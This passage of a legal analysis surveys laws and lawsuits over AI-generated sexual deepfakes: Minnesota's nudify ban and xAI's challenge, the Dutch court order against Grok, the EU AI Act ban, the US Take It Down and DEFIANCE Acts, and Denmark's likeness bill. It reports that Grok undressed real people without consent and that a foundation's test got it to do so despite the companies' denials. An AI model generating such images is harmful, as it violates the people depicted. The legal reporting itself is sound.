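In response to the financial point, the state says xAI can avoid the penalty by changing its product. One of the company's witnesses described image editing as a feature that xAI can switch off selectively. On satire, the state argues that the ban doesn't cover parody because, by definition, no reasonable person would believe it. That argument works for an absurd picture but less well for a realistic one of a politician without his shirt, and the state's fallback is that the satirist can use Photoshop. Similarly, it says consenting adults can take a nude photograph.

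The state argues more broadly that xAI is not speaking, because Grok is a tool and its users supply the expression. On this view, the ban regulates what the tool can do, much as a law might restrict the sale of lock picks. The state also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because it forbids them to make these pictures and has sued one of them for doing so.

Minnesota's argument could make things harder for the people the ban is meant to help. The Grok plaintiffs in California need to show that xAI helped to create the pictures, or Section 230 may protect the company. Minnesota's lawyers say that Grok merely facilitates content that users generate, and they cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a website. The Minnesota act expressly leaves Section 230 intact, so a provider facing a private claim under the ban could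 quote the state's memorandum in its defence. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a machine might generate part of a picture without expressing anything, but a plaintiff would have to explain the distinction to a judge.

The claim that the ban is content-neutral is also hard to accept, because whether a service breaks the law depends on what the picture shows. Grok may edit a picture to show a woman in a raincoat but not in her underwear. The state has a stronger argument that the ban would survive even strict scrutiny. xAI says that existing laws on dissemination and the federal Take It Down Act would achieve the same goal while restricting less speech. But as the state points out, those laws apply only after someone has seen the picture, and a criminal prosecution is possible only if the police can identify and reach the user. This is a good answer to xAI in the case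 of a woman whose pictures may be on a friend's laptop.

xAI also has a procedural problem, because it wants the court to strike down the whole law before anyone has enforced it. To win such a facial challenge, it must show that the ban's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. Child sexual abuse material has no constitutional protection, and neither does obscenity. xAI's tens of thousands of reports to the national center this year suggest that unprotected uses are common, while for lawful pictures that the ban would stop it offers a handful of examples. Critics of the company share some of its doubts, though. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) complains that the law is not narrowly tailored, while accepting that readers may reasonably dislike both Musk and nudify apps.

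### Two refusals and a pause

The courts have so far ruled only on whether Minnesota may enforce the ban while the case continues. On 29 July xAI asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction. Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused it two days later (*Order*, 2026). He noted that xAI had filed nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only three days before it took effect, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

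The judge refused a longer preliminary injunction on 4 September, for much the same reason. He wrote that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest "steeply" favoured the state, since xAI did not dispute that these images cause harm.

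The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the ban on hold on 2 October. On appeal, xAI had disputed that it delayed and had said that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The judges' one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relays a CBS report. Appeals courts normally consider the likely outcome of a case before they grant such a pause, so the judges may see merit in xAI's argument. Or they may have disagreed with Judge Frank only about the delay. No court had yet decided whether the ban is constitutional, and there are no reports of a later ruling by early December.

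It is unclear how far the pause extends. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but Ellison is the only defendant, and xAI asked the district court to stop enforcement against xAI. Federal injunctions generally protect only the parties who sued, especially since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). A Minnesotan might therefore still be able to sue the operator of another nudify tool, or even xAI itself, under the law's private right of action. But a ruling that the ban is unconstitutional would probably end her case.

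### A Dutch foundation sues for people it need not name

Four months before Minnesota's ban took effect, a court in the Netherlands banned Grok from generating images that undress people. The claimant was Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, with support from a victims' fund. No harmed person was a party to the case. Offlimits wrote to xAI and X on 4 February 2026 and got no reply. It applied to the court for an urgent provisional ruling on 19 February and won 35 days later, on 26 March.

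Dutch law allows a foundation to sue to protect other people's similar interests if its articles of association cover those interests and it meets certain safeguards. The safeguards are lighter when the foundation has an idealistic aim and does not seek damages. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) held that Offlimits did not have to name the people it represented or show how many there were, and that it could act for future victims. A victim can therefore benefit from the order without attaching her name to a picture, or even knowing that the picture exists. Jess Asato did attach her name to a picture in England, in a case that *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a test of an AI firm's liability for its outputs.

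Offlimits invoked a long list of rules when it announced the suit, including portrait rights and the Dutch Criminal Code, but the court relied on only two. It applied the General Data Protection Regulation to pictures of real people, because Grok processes someone's personal data when it alters a photograph to undress them, and xAI's privacy policy named the company as the controller for people in the Netherlands. Child sexual abuse material may show a child who doesn't exist and therefore has no personal data, so the court applied general Dutch tort law to it. That law covers conduct contrary to unwritten standards of proper behaviour in society.

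Much of the case depended on a test by Offlimits. In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers "categorically" denied that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without their consent. On 9 March, the day the two sides met, Offlimits used an ordinary photograph of a real man to get Grok to make a video of him undressing. Grok did not check whether he had agreed. The companies replied that they had repeated the foundation's prompts and that Grok on X had refused them. This did not reassure the judge, who also noted that the safeguards apparently did not cover Grok's standalone app, and that the companies had not tested prompts that specified a child's age, because the law forbids making such material.

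xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users did, as the Cyprus Mail reported in *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). It also argued, as it does in the United States, that the user makes the picture and Grok is just a tool. The court did not decide whether xAI was liable for the pictures. It held that it could order xAI to stop either way, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is the appropriate party to prevent them. A US plaintiff seeking damages can spend years arguing about exactly the question that the Amsterdam court left open.

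The judge's answer on perfect prevention was less satisfying. The companies had said both that Grok could not produce child abuse images and that nobody could guarantee complete compliance, and the court held the contradiction against them. It added that they would owe nothing if the tool was as safe as they claimed. But even if a filter missed only one request in a million, xAI would be in breach when that one got through. xAI can reduce the risk by removing the editing feature, which may be what the order is meant to encourage.

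The order forbids xAI to use Grok to generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands, unless those people have expressly consented. It also bars child sexual abuse material there and forbids X to offer Grok on its platform while Grok is in breach. xAI must confirm to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. Each of the three companies owes €100,000 for every day of non-compliance, up to €10 million each. The penalties go to Offlimits, not to the people in the pictures. The companies also had to pay €2,226.57 in costs.

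Offlimits (2026) argues that, in practice, Grok can no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, because it does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The court did not order a worldwide ban. The official summary in the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), limits the ban to images of people who live in the Netherlands and to images made or distributed there. xAI could in theory comply by identifying Dutch residents, but a photograph seldom shows where its subject lives.

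In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. This suggests that the judge was right to doubt the companies' assurances. It does not prove that xAI broke the Dutch order, which would require a picture of someone living in the Netherlands or illegal images of children there. There are no reports of an appeal or of xAI paying a penalty.

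### The European Union's ban

The European Union now has a general ban on nudification apps. Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July according to ComplexDiscovery, added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The new Article 5(1)(ba), which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in "sexually explicit activities". The ban does not apply if the person's consent is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks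 either rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The deal that EU legislators reached in May was narrower than point (ba), which, read on its own, would seem to ban any image model that ever produced such a picture. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, the deal covered systems sold to make this material, systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and deployers who use a system to make it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Such safeguards therefore give the provider of a general-purpose model a defence under EU law, whereas even careful filtering is no defence in Minnesota. How good the filters must be is still unsettled, and the Commission is consulting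 on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) notes.

The ban does not itself give the person depicted a claim for damages. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, she can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, even if she has no account with the provider. The authority may fine the company, but she won't receive the fine. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for deployers, so it probably doesn't cover a man who uses AI at home to make nude images from his friends' photographs.

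She may be able to use the ban indirectly. In the Netherlands, for example, breaching a statutory duty can be a tort if the duty exists to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered, and a rule that depends on her consent seems likely to qualify. A nudify tool sold in breach of the ban also seems to count as defective under the new Product Liability Directive, but she would still need to have suffered a kind of loss that the directive covers. Courts have not yet had time to rule on either argument.

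Enforcement may be the bigger problem. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is hardly a fair test of a law, but the Commission had already opened an investigation into Grok on X in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle (2026) asks in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

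### Existing pictures and future ones

A ban on the tool does little for someone whose picture already exists. Switching off Grok's editing feature would not find or delete copies of earlier pictures. The Amsterdam order goes a little further than the other two because it also forbids xAI to distribute the images. A woman in Rotterdam who found an old deepfake of herself on Grok's website could ask Offlimits to enforce the order, but it would not help her remove a copy from an unrelated pornography site.

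People who haven't been depicted yet stand to gain much more. They usually can't sue for themselves, because they haven't been injured and don't know which of them will be. An attorney general, a regulator or a foundation can act for all of them before the harm happens.

How much a ban protects victims depends on what users do when a tool disappears. Some will look for another one, or download an open-weight model and run it at home, where no company can switch it off. Others may not bother. Minnesota legislators received reports that boys in several states had used widely available apps to undress photographs of classmates and shared the results in the lunchroom or on the school bus. Even if a few obscure sites survive, a ban seems most likely to stop this kind of impulsive use, though nobody appears to have measured the effect.

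A man who makes pornographic pictures of more than 80 women he knows is probably harder to deter. If a man did this in Minnesota today, and the ban survived xAI's challenge, each woman could sue the company that supplied the tool without proving that he had shown the pictures to anyone.

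## The Take It Down Act: removal within 48 hours

In the United States, the federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate picture once the person in it asks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. A separate part of the Act, which took effect a year earlier, makes it a crime to publish such pictures.

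The Act covers real pictures as well as fabricated ones, so the woman in the picture doesn't have to prove that AI made it or find out which tool did, as she would have to before suing under Minnesota's ban.

The picture does have to be intimate, as defined in a 2022 federal law, which covers exposed genitals, an exposed pubic area, anus or female nipple, sexually explicit conduct and a few other cases. A bikini alone does not meet that definition. When Grok put the South Carolina woman who began the class action into a revealing bikini, X took until the third day to remove the picture. The 48-hour limit probably would not apply to that picture today, or to many of the others that Grok posted last winter.

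### From request to removal

The person in the picture can file the request herself or authorise someone else to do it. She doesn't need an account. The Act gives the right to any "identifiable individual", and the FTC tells platforms in its business guidance that the protections are not limited to account holders. But it only asks them to "consider" how to give people without an account an easy way to file.

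For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and sites three times in the week before the law's compliance deadline. It found a way to report an intimate deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. On five, including Bluesky and Twitch, it found no form that worked without logging in, although two of the five said they would open one on the day of the deadline.

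A valid request is a short written document with a physical or electronic signature, contact details, enough information for the platform to find the picture, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual. She should add anything that helps show this, which for a deepfake may be as simple as saying that she never posed for it. She doesn't need a police report or a court order, and she doesn't have to swear under penalty of perjury.

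A platform may still want to check who she is. If it replies by asking for a copy of her passport, the Act does not specify whether the 48 hours keep running. The law firm ZwillGen says that exactly what triggers the duty to remove is perhaps the most significant unanswered question about the law.

The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", so she does not have to find every repost herself. The FTC also advises platforms to give each request a tracking number and to tell her whether they removed the picture and, if they didn't, why, but the Act does not require them to answer her.

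If the picture is still up after the deadline, she can complain to the FTC through a dedicated website, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). She names the platform, says where the picture is and describes what happened when she asked for its removal. One complaint can cover up to five pictures on the same platform, and the FTC tells people to leave out duplicates. It also accepts complaints about missing or broken request forms, and complaints that someone else files with her permission. But the FTC warns that only the platform can remove the picture. The agency can investigate the platform and take it to court, but that is unlikely to help her within the week.

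### One picture in six places

Suppose a man makes an intimate deepfake of a woman he used to work with and posts it on a social network. Several strangers repost it there, and one of them crops it and adds a caption. The man also sends it to a friend in a direct message on the network, and the friend saves it on his phone. Somebody copies the original to a discussion forum. At nine on Monday morning the woman, who has no account with either service, reports the original post to the social network, which has until nine on Wednesday morning to remove it.

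| Copy | Does Monday's request cover it? | What else she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Original post | Yes | Complain to the FTC if it is still up on Wednesday |
| Identical reposts | Yes, if the network knows of them or can find them with reasonable effort | Report any that survive |
| Cropped copy with a caption | Probably not, because it is no longer identical | Report it separately, which starts another 48 hours |
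| Copy on the forum | No | File a second request with the forum |
| Direct message | Unclear | Report it, if she can learn where it is |
| File on the friend's phone | No | Nothing under the removal rules |

The cropped copy may stay up even though the network could probably recognise it. Platforms find copies by comparing hashes. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A perceptual hash summarises what the picture looks like, so a lightly edited copy gets a similar value, and the platform can decide how close a match must be. Heavy cropping can defeat a perceptual hash too. The word "identical" gives careless platforms an excuse not to use perceptual hashes, though careful ones will use them anyway.

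She can use StopNCII, a free tool run by the Revenge Porn Helpline, for the forum and for sites where the picture has not yet appeared. The FTC explains that the tool makes a fingerprint of the picture and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, so that they can block matching uploads. She needs a copy of the deepfake to use it, and it has no effect on platforms that don't participate.

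The direct message is the hardest case. The FTC's guidance lists messages among the places where intimate content might appear, and messaging services among the platforms that the Act may cover. But the right to removal applies to pictures "published" on a platform, and the Act does not define publishing, so sending a picture to one friend may not qualify. Even if it does, she has to tell the network where the picture is, and she can't see the message. Indicator points out that a lot of this material circulates in private groups and disappearing messages that victims cannot reach. If the man had sent the picture by email, the removal rules would not apply, because they exclude email.

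### Do platforms comply?

In 2024, a person shown in an intimate deepfake mostly depended on the platform's own rules to get it removed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how well those rules worked on X. They used AI to generate nude pictures of people who do not exist, uploaded 50, and reported them while posing as the people shown. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of those reported as non-consensual nudity in three weeks.

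The gap is too wide to be due to chance. In an interview with Hindi (2026) for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, lead author Qiwei Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own stated policies. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, protects a host from liability for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a proper notice. In 2024, X faced no comparable risk if it ignored a report of nudity.

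This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from others. X allows consensual adult content, so a nudity report requires a judgement about consent, whereas a copyright notice comes with a formal statement that a moderator can more or less take at face value. Different staff may also handle the two kinds of report. The study covered only one platform at one time, and its victims were fictional, so no moderator could have recognised them.

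Copyright is a poor substitute for a law on intimate pictures. *A Law of One's Own* (2024) criticises its use for this purpose because Congress wrote the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act for copyright holders, not for the people in a picture. The photographer usually owns the copyright. A woman whose abuser made a fake image from her selfie may have a claim, but if her sister took the photograph, any claim belongs to her sister.

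Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since the 48-hour rule took effect. Indicator tested whether platforms had forms, which is easier to check than whether they act on them. Li thinks the new law might fix the failure the audit found. She adds that survivors still have to search for the pictures, document them, report them and start again when they reappear on another site. The Berkman Klein Center's *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper on reporting systems for intimate images, similarly calls those systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

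The FTC has so far mostly sent letters. In the week before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties, according to the FTC (2026). The agency then warned 12 companies that run nudify tools. As of early December, there were no reports of lawsuits or fines under the removal rules.

The letters may still matter later, because a company that breaks an FTC rule owes civil penalties only if it knew, or in the circumstances must have known, that its conduct was unlawful. A company that has received a warning letter will struggle to claim it didn't know.

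### Is a chatbot a "covered platform"?

The template for the nudify warnings, dated 20 May, says that FTC staff have "reason to believe" that the recipient is a covered platform and lacks a removal process. It adds that this is not a formal determination (FTC (2026)). Whether the Act applies to AI tools in general is unsettled.

A website or app that serves the public is a covered platform if it primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, or if it publishes, curates, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate pictures in the regular course of its business. The FTC's letter does not specify which definition applies to nudify tools, but the second fits them well, because a company that sells pictures of undressed strangers makes such pictures available as its regular business.

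The operator of a nudify tool could argue that the right to removal covers only pictures "published on the covered platform". If the tool sends the picture to one customer and shows it to nobody else, the picture may not count as published, and the harmed person may have nothing to report. She also couldn't tell the company where to find it.

General-purpose chatbots have a stronger argument that the Act does not cover them. They mainly answer questions, and a typical conversation is private, so it is hard to call them a forum. It is also hard to argue that they make intimate deepfakes available in the regular course of business, at least if they try to refuse such requests. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*, a law firm's guide for AI companies, advises that coverage depends more on what a company lets users do than on what it calls itself.

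Coverage can therefore depend on a service's sharing features. X is clearly a covered platform, so the Act applies to an intimate deepfake that Grok posts there as a public reply. Grok's own website is a less clear case. If it has a gallery where users can show their creations to the public, the FTC could treat that gallery as a separate forum. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan write in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the test appears to apply service by service, but that it is unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service".

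xAI's argument in the lawsuits, that users create the pictures, would be awkward here. On that view, a public gallery of Grok's pictures is user-generated content, and the site that hosts it looks more like a covered platform. If xAI argued instead that the pictures are Grok's own work, it would help the plaintiffs in California.

The Act is probably best read as covering an image generator with a public gallery, but not a chatbot that shows each picture only to the user who asked for it. A wider reading would do little for a harmed person, because removal would delete the provider's copy but not the user's, and it would not stop him from making another. To stop him, she would have to rely on whatever reporting channel the provider offers.

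### Penalties without damages

A platform that ignores a valid request risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, paid to the US Treasury. Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing violation can count separately, so a picture that stays up for ten days after the deadline could in theory cost the platform $530,880.

The harmed person cannot sue the platform under the Act, because Congress assigned enforcement to the FTC and did not include a private right of action. The Act also does not require the platform to tell her who posted the picture or to keep the records that would identify him. If she wants to sue him, she should ask the platform to preserve those records when she files her removal request.

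The victim has two limited ways to recover money. Because the Act treats a failure to remove as a breach of an FTC rule, the FTC can apparently ask a court to make the platform compensate the people it injured as well as pay a penalty. She can't force the agency to do this, and it would have to show that the delay itself caused an injury. She can also receive restitution. If a court convicts the man who published the picture, it must order him to repay her losses, such as therapy costs and lost wages. For that to happen, the police must find him, a prosecutor must take the case, and he must have money to pay her.

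The DEFIANCE Act would let her sue without waiting for either of them. In 2022, Congress gave people a right to sue over the disclosure of real intimate pictures. The U.S. Congress's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, as the Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, would extend that right to deepfakes. She could sue anyone who knowingly made a deepfake of her and knew, or recklessly disregarded, both that she had not consented and that it was likely to harm her. She could sue even if nobody had shared the picture. She could also sue people who knowingly disclosed it, who held it intending to disclose it, or who asked for it and received it.

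Instead of proving her losses, she could choose a fixed sum of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Or she could claim her actual damages together with the defendant's profits, which might be worth more against someone who sold the pictures on a large scale. The court could add punitive damages and legal fees, order the defendant to delete the picture, and let her use a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue, a long limit that helps people who, like Mallory Jones, find out late. The ten years would run from the day she reasonably discovered the violation, or from her eighteenth birthday if that came later.

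The Take It Down Act covers a deepfake only if it looks authentic to a reasonable person "when viewed as a whole", so someone who stamps "AI-generated" across the picture could argue that it doesn't qualify. The DEFIANCE Act would expressly rule out that argument.

But it would not let victims sue a platform for missing the 48-hour deadline, and it would leave Section 230 unchanged, so a platform that merely hosted the picture would keep its usual defence. AI providers could argue that an automated system that makes pictures on request does not "knowingly" produce any particular one. That argument would be harder to make for a company that promises customers they can undress any girl they want than for OpenAI. In most cases the defendant would be the user, who can be hard to find and to collect from.

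The DEFIANCE Act has stalled in the House of Representatives. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). In early December the bill was still at the House desk without a vote, according to Semblen's tracker of congressional positions, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in January, supporters will have to start again in both chambers. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* calls the weeks before the December break the last chance.

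### False requests and encrypted messages

A system this fast will sometimes remove the wrong material. Suppose someone with a grudge against a sex worker files a request in her name to remove photographs that she posted herself. The platform risks $53,088 for rejecting a genuine request but very little for granting a false one, because the Act shields it from liability for removing material in good faith where unlawful publication seems apparent. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, described the result to Indicator as "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries especially about requests aimed at trans people, sex workers and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump told Congress last year that he would use the bill for himself too.

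The Act gives the sex worker no way to get her photographs restored. It doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal, and it has no penalty for bad-faith requests, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* complains. The 1998 copyright law has both. It lets the uploader send a counter-notice, and the host generally has to restore the material after about two weeks unless the person who complained goes to court.

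Copying that procedure would be a mistake because a man who had posted a deepfake could send a counter-notice, and the woman in it would then have to sue him to keep it down. A better procedure would keep the deepfake down while a staff member reviewed his appeal. The Act already allows platforms to offer this.

Supporters can also point to the Act's text, which punishes a failure to "reasonably comply" and so leaves some room to reject a request that is obviously false. A political cartoon or a news article is not an intimate picture, so nobody can make a valid request about one. These limits help only if the platform takes the time to look at the material. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argues that platforms should do more than the law requires, but it acknowledges that such systems attract abusive requests and calls for companies to be more open about how they respond.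 Techdirt also wants companies to cover the new requests in their transparency reports. Without figures on these requests, nobody outside the companies can tell whether wrongful removals are rare.

Pfefferkorn also expects political bias in enforcement. She thinks platforms close to the administration, particularly X, may face few consequences whatever they do. The FTC sent X the same reminder as its competitors, but that is weak evidence of impartial enforcement until the agency takes someone to court.

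The removal rules exempt email but not end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender and recipient, not the company, can read a message. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have warned that the Act could push services to weaken their encryption or scan what people send.

Encrypted services have a decent argument that the Act does not require them to scan messages. They only have to make reasonable efforts to remove known copies, and a company can't know of a copy it can't read. If the friend in the example reported the direct message himself, his app could send the picture to the company without breaking anyone else's encryption. A cautious company might scan anyway, but the FTC could remove most of the worry by stating that the Act does not require it.

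### Europe, Britain and India

The European Union has no 48-hour limit, but its Digital Services Act gives both the person who complains and the uploader more procedural protections. Anyone, with or without an account, can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The service must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the person who complained what it decided and how to challenge the decision. If it removes the content, it must also give the uploader its reasons.

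Either side then has at least six months to appeal through the platform's free complaint system. They can also go to a certified outside dispute body, although its decisions are not binding. Small companies are exempt from these appeal duties. Platforms must warn and then suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices. Together these rules deal with most of the American objections about false requests, but they leave the time limit uncertain, so a platform that spent a week on a difficult notice would not clearly be breaking the law.

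European notices also cover more pictures, because the content only has to be illegal under EU or national law. A bikini deepfake that breaches data-protection rules could qualify. The Digital Services Act also lets "recipients of the service" claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of its duties. Recipients are people who use the service, which could be a problem for a woman without an account. She could argue that she used the site by visiting it to look for her picture.

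The European Commission supervises the largest platforms directly. On 26 January 2026 it opened formal proceedings against X over Grok. The main issue is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, including the spread of sexual deepfakes, before it deployed Grok's functions in the EU. X could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The people shown in the deepfakes are not parties to the case and would receive none of the money, but a decision against X could help them show that X had broken its duties. That decision may take a long time, since the law sets no deadline. The Commission took two years to reach its first fine against X, €120 million in December 2025 for unrelated breaches.

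The British government announced in February 2026 that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to introduce a rule similar to the American one. Platforms would have to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The government also wants victims to report an image only once, after which other platforms would block it too. In the example, the woman would not have to make her second request to the forum.

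India has set platforms a much shorter deadline since 20 February 2026. They have two hours, down from 24, to act when someone shown in nude or sexual content, or a person acting for them, complains. The rule also covers impersonation, including "artificially morphed images", so it can apply to a fabricated picture without nudity. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection for what its users post. The short deadline greatly limits the time a picture has to spread, but it also makes it harder for moderators to notice when the person complaining is not the person in the picture.

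## Denmark's deepfake law: a right in one's own face and voice

Someone took a photograph from the profile of Zenia Stampe, Denmark's culture minister, and turned it into a video in which she appeared to speak. The video did not show her naked, nobody used it to get money, and it may even have carried the word "satire". She still felt violated at seeing her face and body turned into something people might mistake for her, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a politician whose likeness people had misused in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland.

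The American removal rules don't cover videos like these, because the videos aren't intimate. Older law often doesn't help either. Suppose someone posts a realistic video of a retired teacher praising a plan for a new bypass, when she never said any of it and has no opinion on the subject. Defamation law requires a false statement that harms her reputation, and her neighbours think no worse of her. Privacy law is a poor fit too, since the video reveals nothing private.

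On 8 October 2026 Stampe introduced a bill that would let the teacher have the video removed simply because it is a realistic copy of her published without her consent.

### What the rule would forbid

The bill follows an agreement that nine Danish parties reached in June 2025. The culture ministry worked out the details in an earlier version, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), which Denmark sent to the European Commission. The October bill keeps the draft's main idea and its exception for satire, but other details may have changed.

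Section 73a of the draft forbids making a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. These characteristics include appearance, voice and movements, and a distinctive voice alone can qualify. The ban applies regardless of the tool used, so it also covers skilled edits made without AI.

An imitation is "realistic" if people could confuse it with the real person. The rule would probably still cover a video that gives someone discreet elf ears, but probably not one that gives them neon-green skin and pink eyes. A clear label also reduces the risk of confusion, and the ministry's notes suggest that a plainly labelled imitation will often be lawful. The rule would then not help someone who feels as Stampe does, because a label keeps the audience from being fooled but doesn't stop others from using her face.

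The right belongs to every natural person, including foreigners, and lasts until 50 years after the year of their death. A separate section protects performers against imitations of their performances. Both rules prohibit only publication. A man may make a deepfake of the teacher and show it at a private party, and a provider whose model makes it for him alone probably doesn't infringe her right. By contrast, Minnesota's ban on nudify tools applies to the company that makes the picture available, not to the user.

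The draft mainly targets the platform. Karttunen (2026) notes in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* that a report under the EU's Digital Services Act has to explain why the content is illegal. The teacher could do that in two sentences. If the platform ignored her, the Danish regulator or the European Commission could fine it, according to Kulturministeriet, the culture ministry. The ministry also says the rules apply only in Denmark, so people in other countries could still watch a video that was blocked in Denmark.

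The teacher might not get any money. The draft adds performers, but not ordinary people, to the part of the copyright act under which an infringer owes reasonable payment for the use and may owe compensation for non-financial harm. Ordinary people would have to claim under Denmark's general civil law. Axelsson writes in *Owning the Self*, a law firm's newsletter on the 2025 proposal, that people could claim compensation even without harm to their reputation. That may be right, because the breach doesn't depend on reputation, but the teacher would still need to persuade a court that her annoyance warrants compensation. The court could also order the video's removal, but there is no criminal penalty.

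### Still not in force

Denmark planned to bring the draft into force on 1 July 2026. The Commission sent comments on 3 February, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Preiss (2026) reported in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* that the Commission asked for revisions because the draft risked breaching EU rules and expanding platforms' liability, and that it questioned whether intellectual property law was the right tool.

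The objection about liability fairly clearly concerns the draft's rules for platforms. For performers, the draft applies the strict copyright rules that make content-sharing services liable for what their users upload. It doesn't do so for anyone else, so a singer would have a stronger claim against a platform than the teacher would.

Stampe hopes the new bill will take effect at the start of 2027. As of early December 2026 it was not in force, so nobody could use it yet.

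### What an owner doesn't have to prove

A right in one's likeness works much like ownership of an object, which the owner can demand back without proving that it was damaged. The teacher would need to show that the video is a realistic copy of her and that someone published it. The publisher would then have to prove that she consented. She would not have to prove that the video was intimate, that it conveyed something false about her, or that it harmed her.

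Denmark's existing laws cover only some deepfakes. The criminal code's rule on identity theft applies only if the manipulation was improper and intentional, and the victim normally has to bring the case herself. Marketing law covers only commercial uses. According to Karttunen, some experts think that the change would add little and that Denmark should concentrate on enforcing the laws it has. They have a point about the worst cases. If hundreds of fake posts about Greenland are already illegal, a second law against them won't help find the people responsible. But the new right would help the teacher, because a moderator can judge whether a video looks like her far more easily than whether it is "improper" under the Danish criminal code.

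Calling this copyright is misleading, though, because copyright protects original works, and a face or voice isn't one. The culture ministry itself says the new rights are not copyright, and it proposed renaming the statute the "Copyright etc. Act".

Classifying likeness as property also matters in the United States, because Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, found that dating advertisements on Facebook were using a security-camera picture of her. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a federal appeals court held that her claim under Pennsylvania's likeness law fell within the exception, so Facebook could not use Section 230 to block it. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, applies the exception only to federal intellectual property law, so the Grok plaintiffs there can't rely on it for their claims under the state's likeness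 laws. They could if Congress created a federal right.

### Satire, and who decides what it is

The Danish bill allows satire, parody and political or social criticism unless it amounts to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The draft's examples of such misinformation include a realistic imitation of the chief of police urging people to take the law into their own hands and a fake of a well-known person telling viewers to make a particular large financial transaction.

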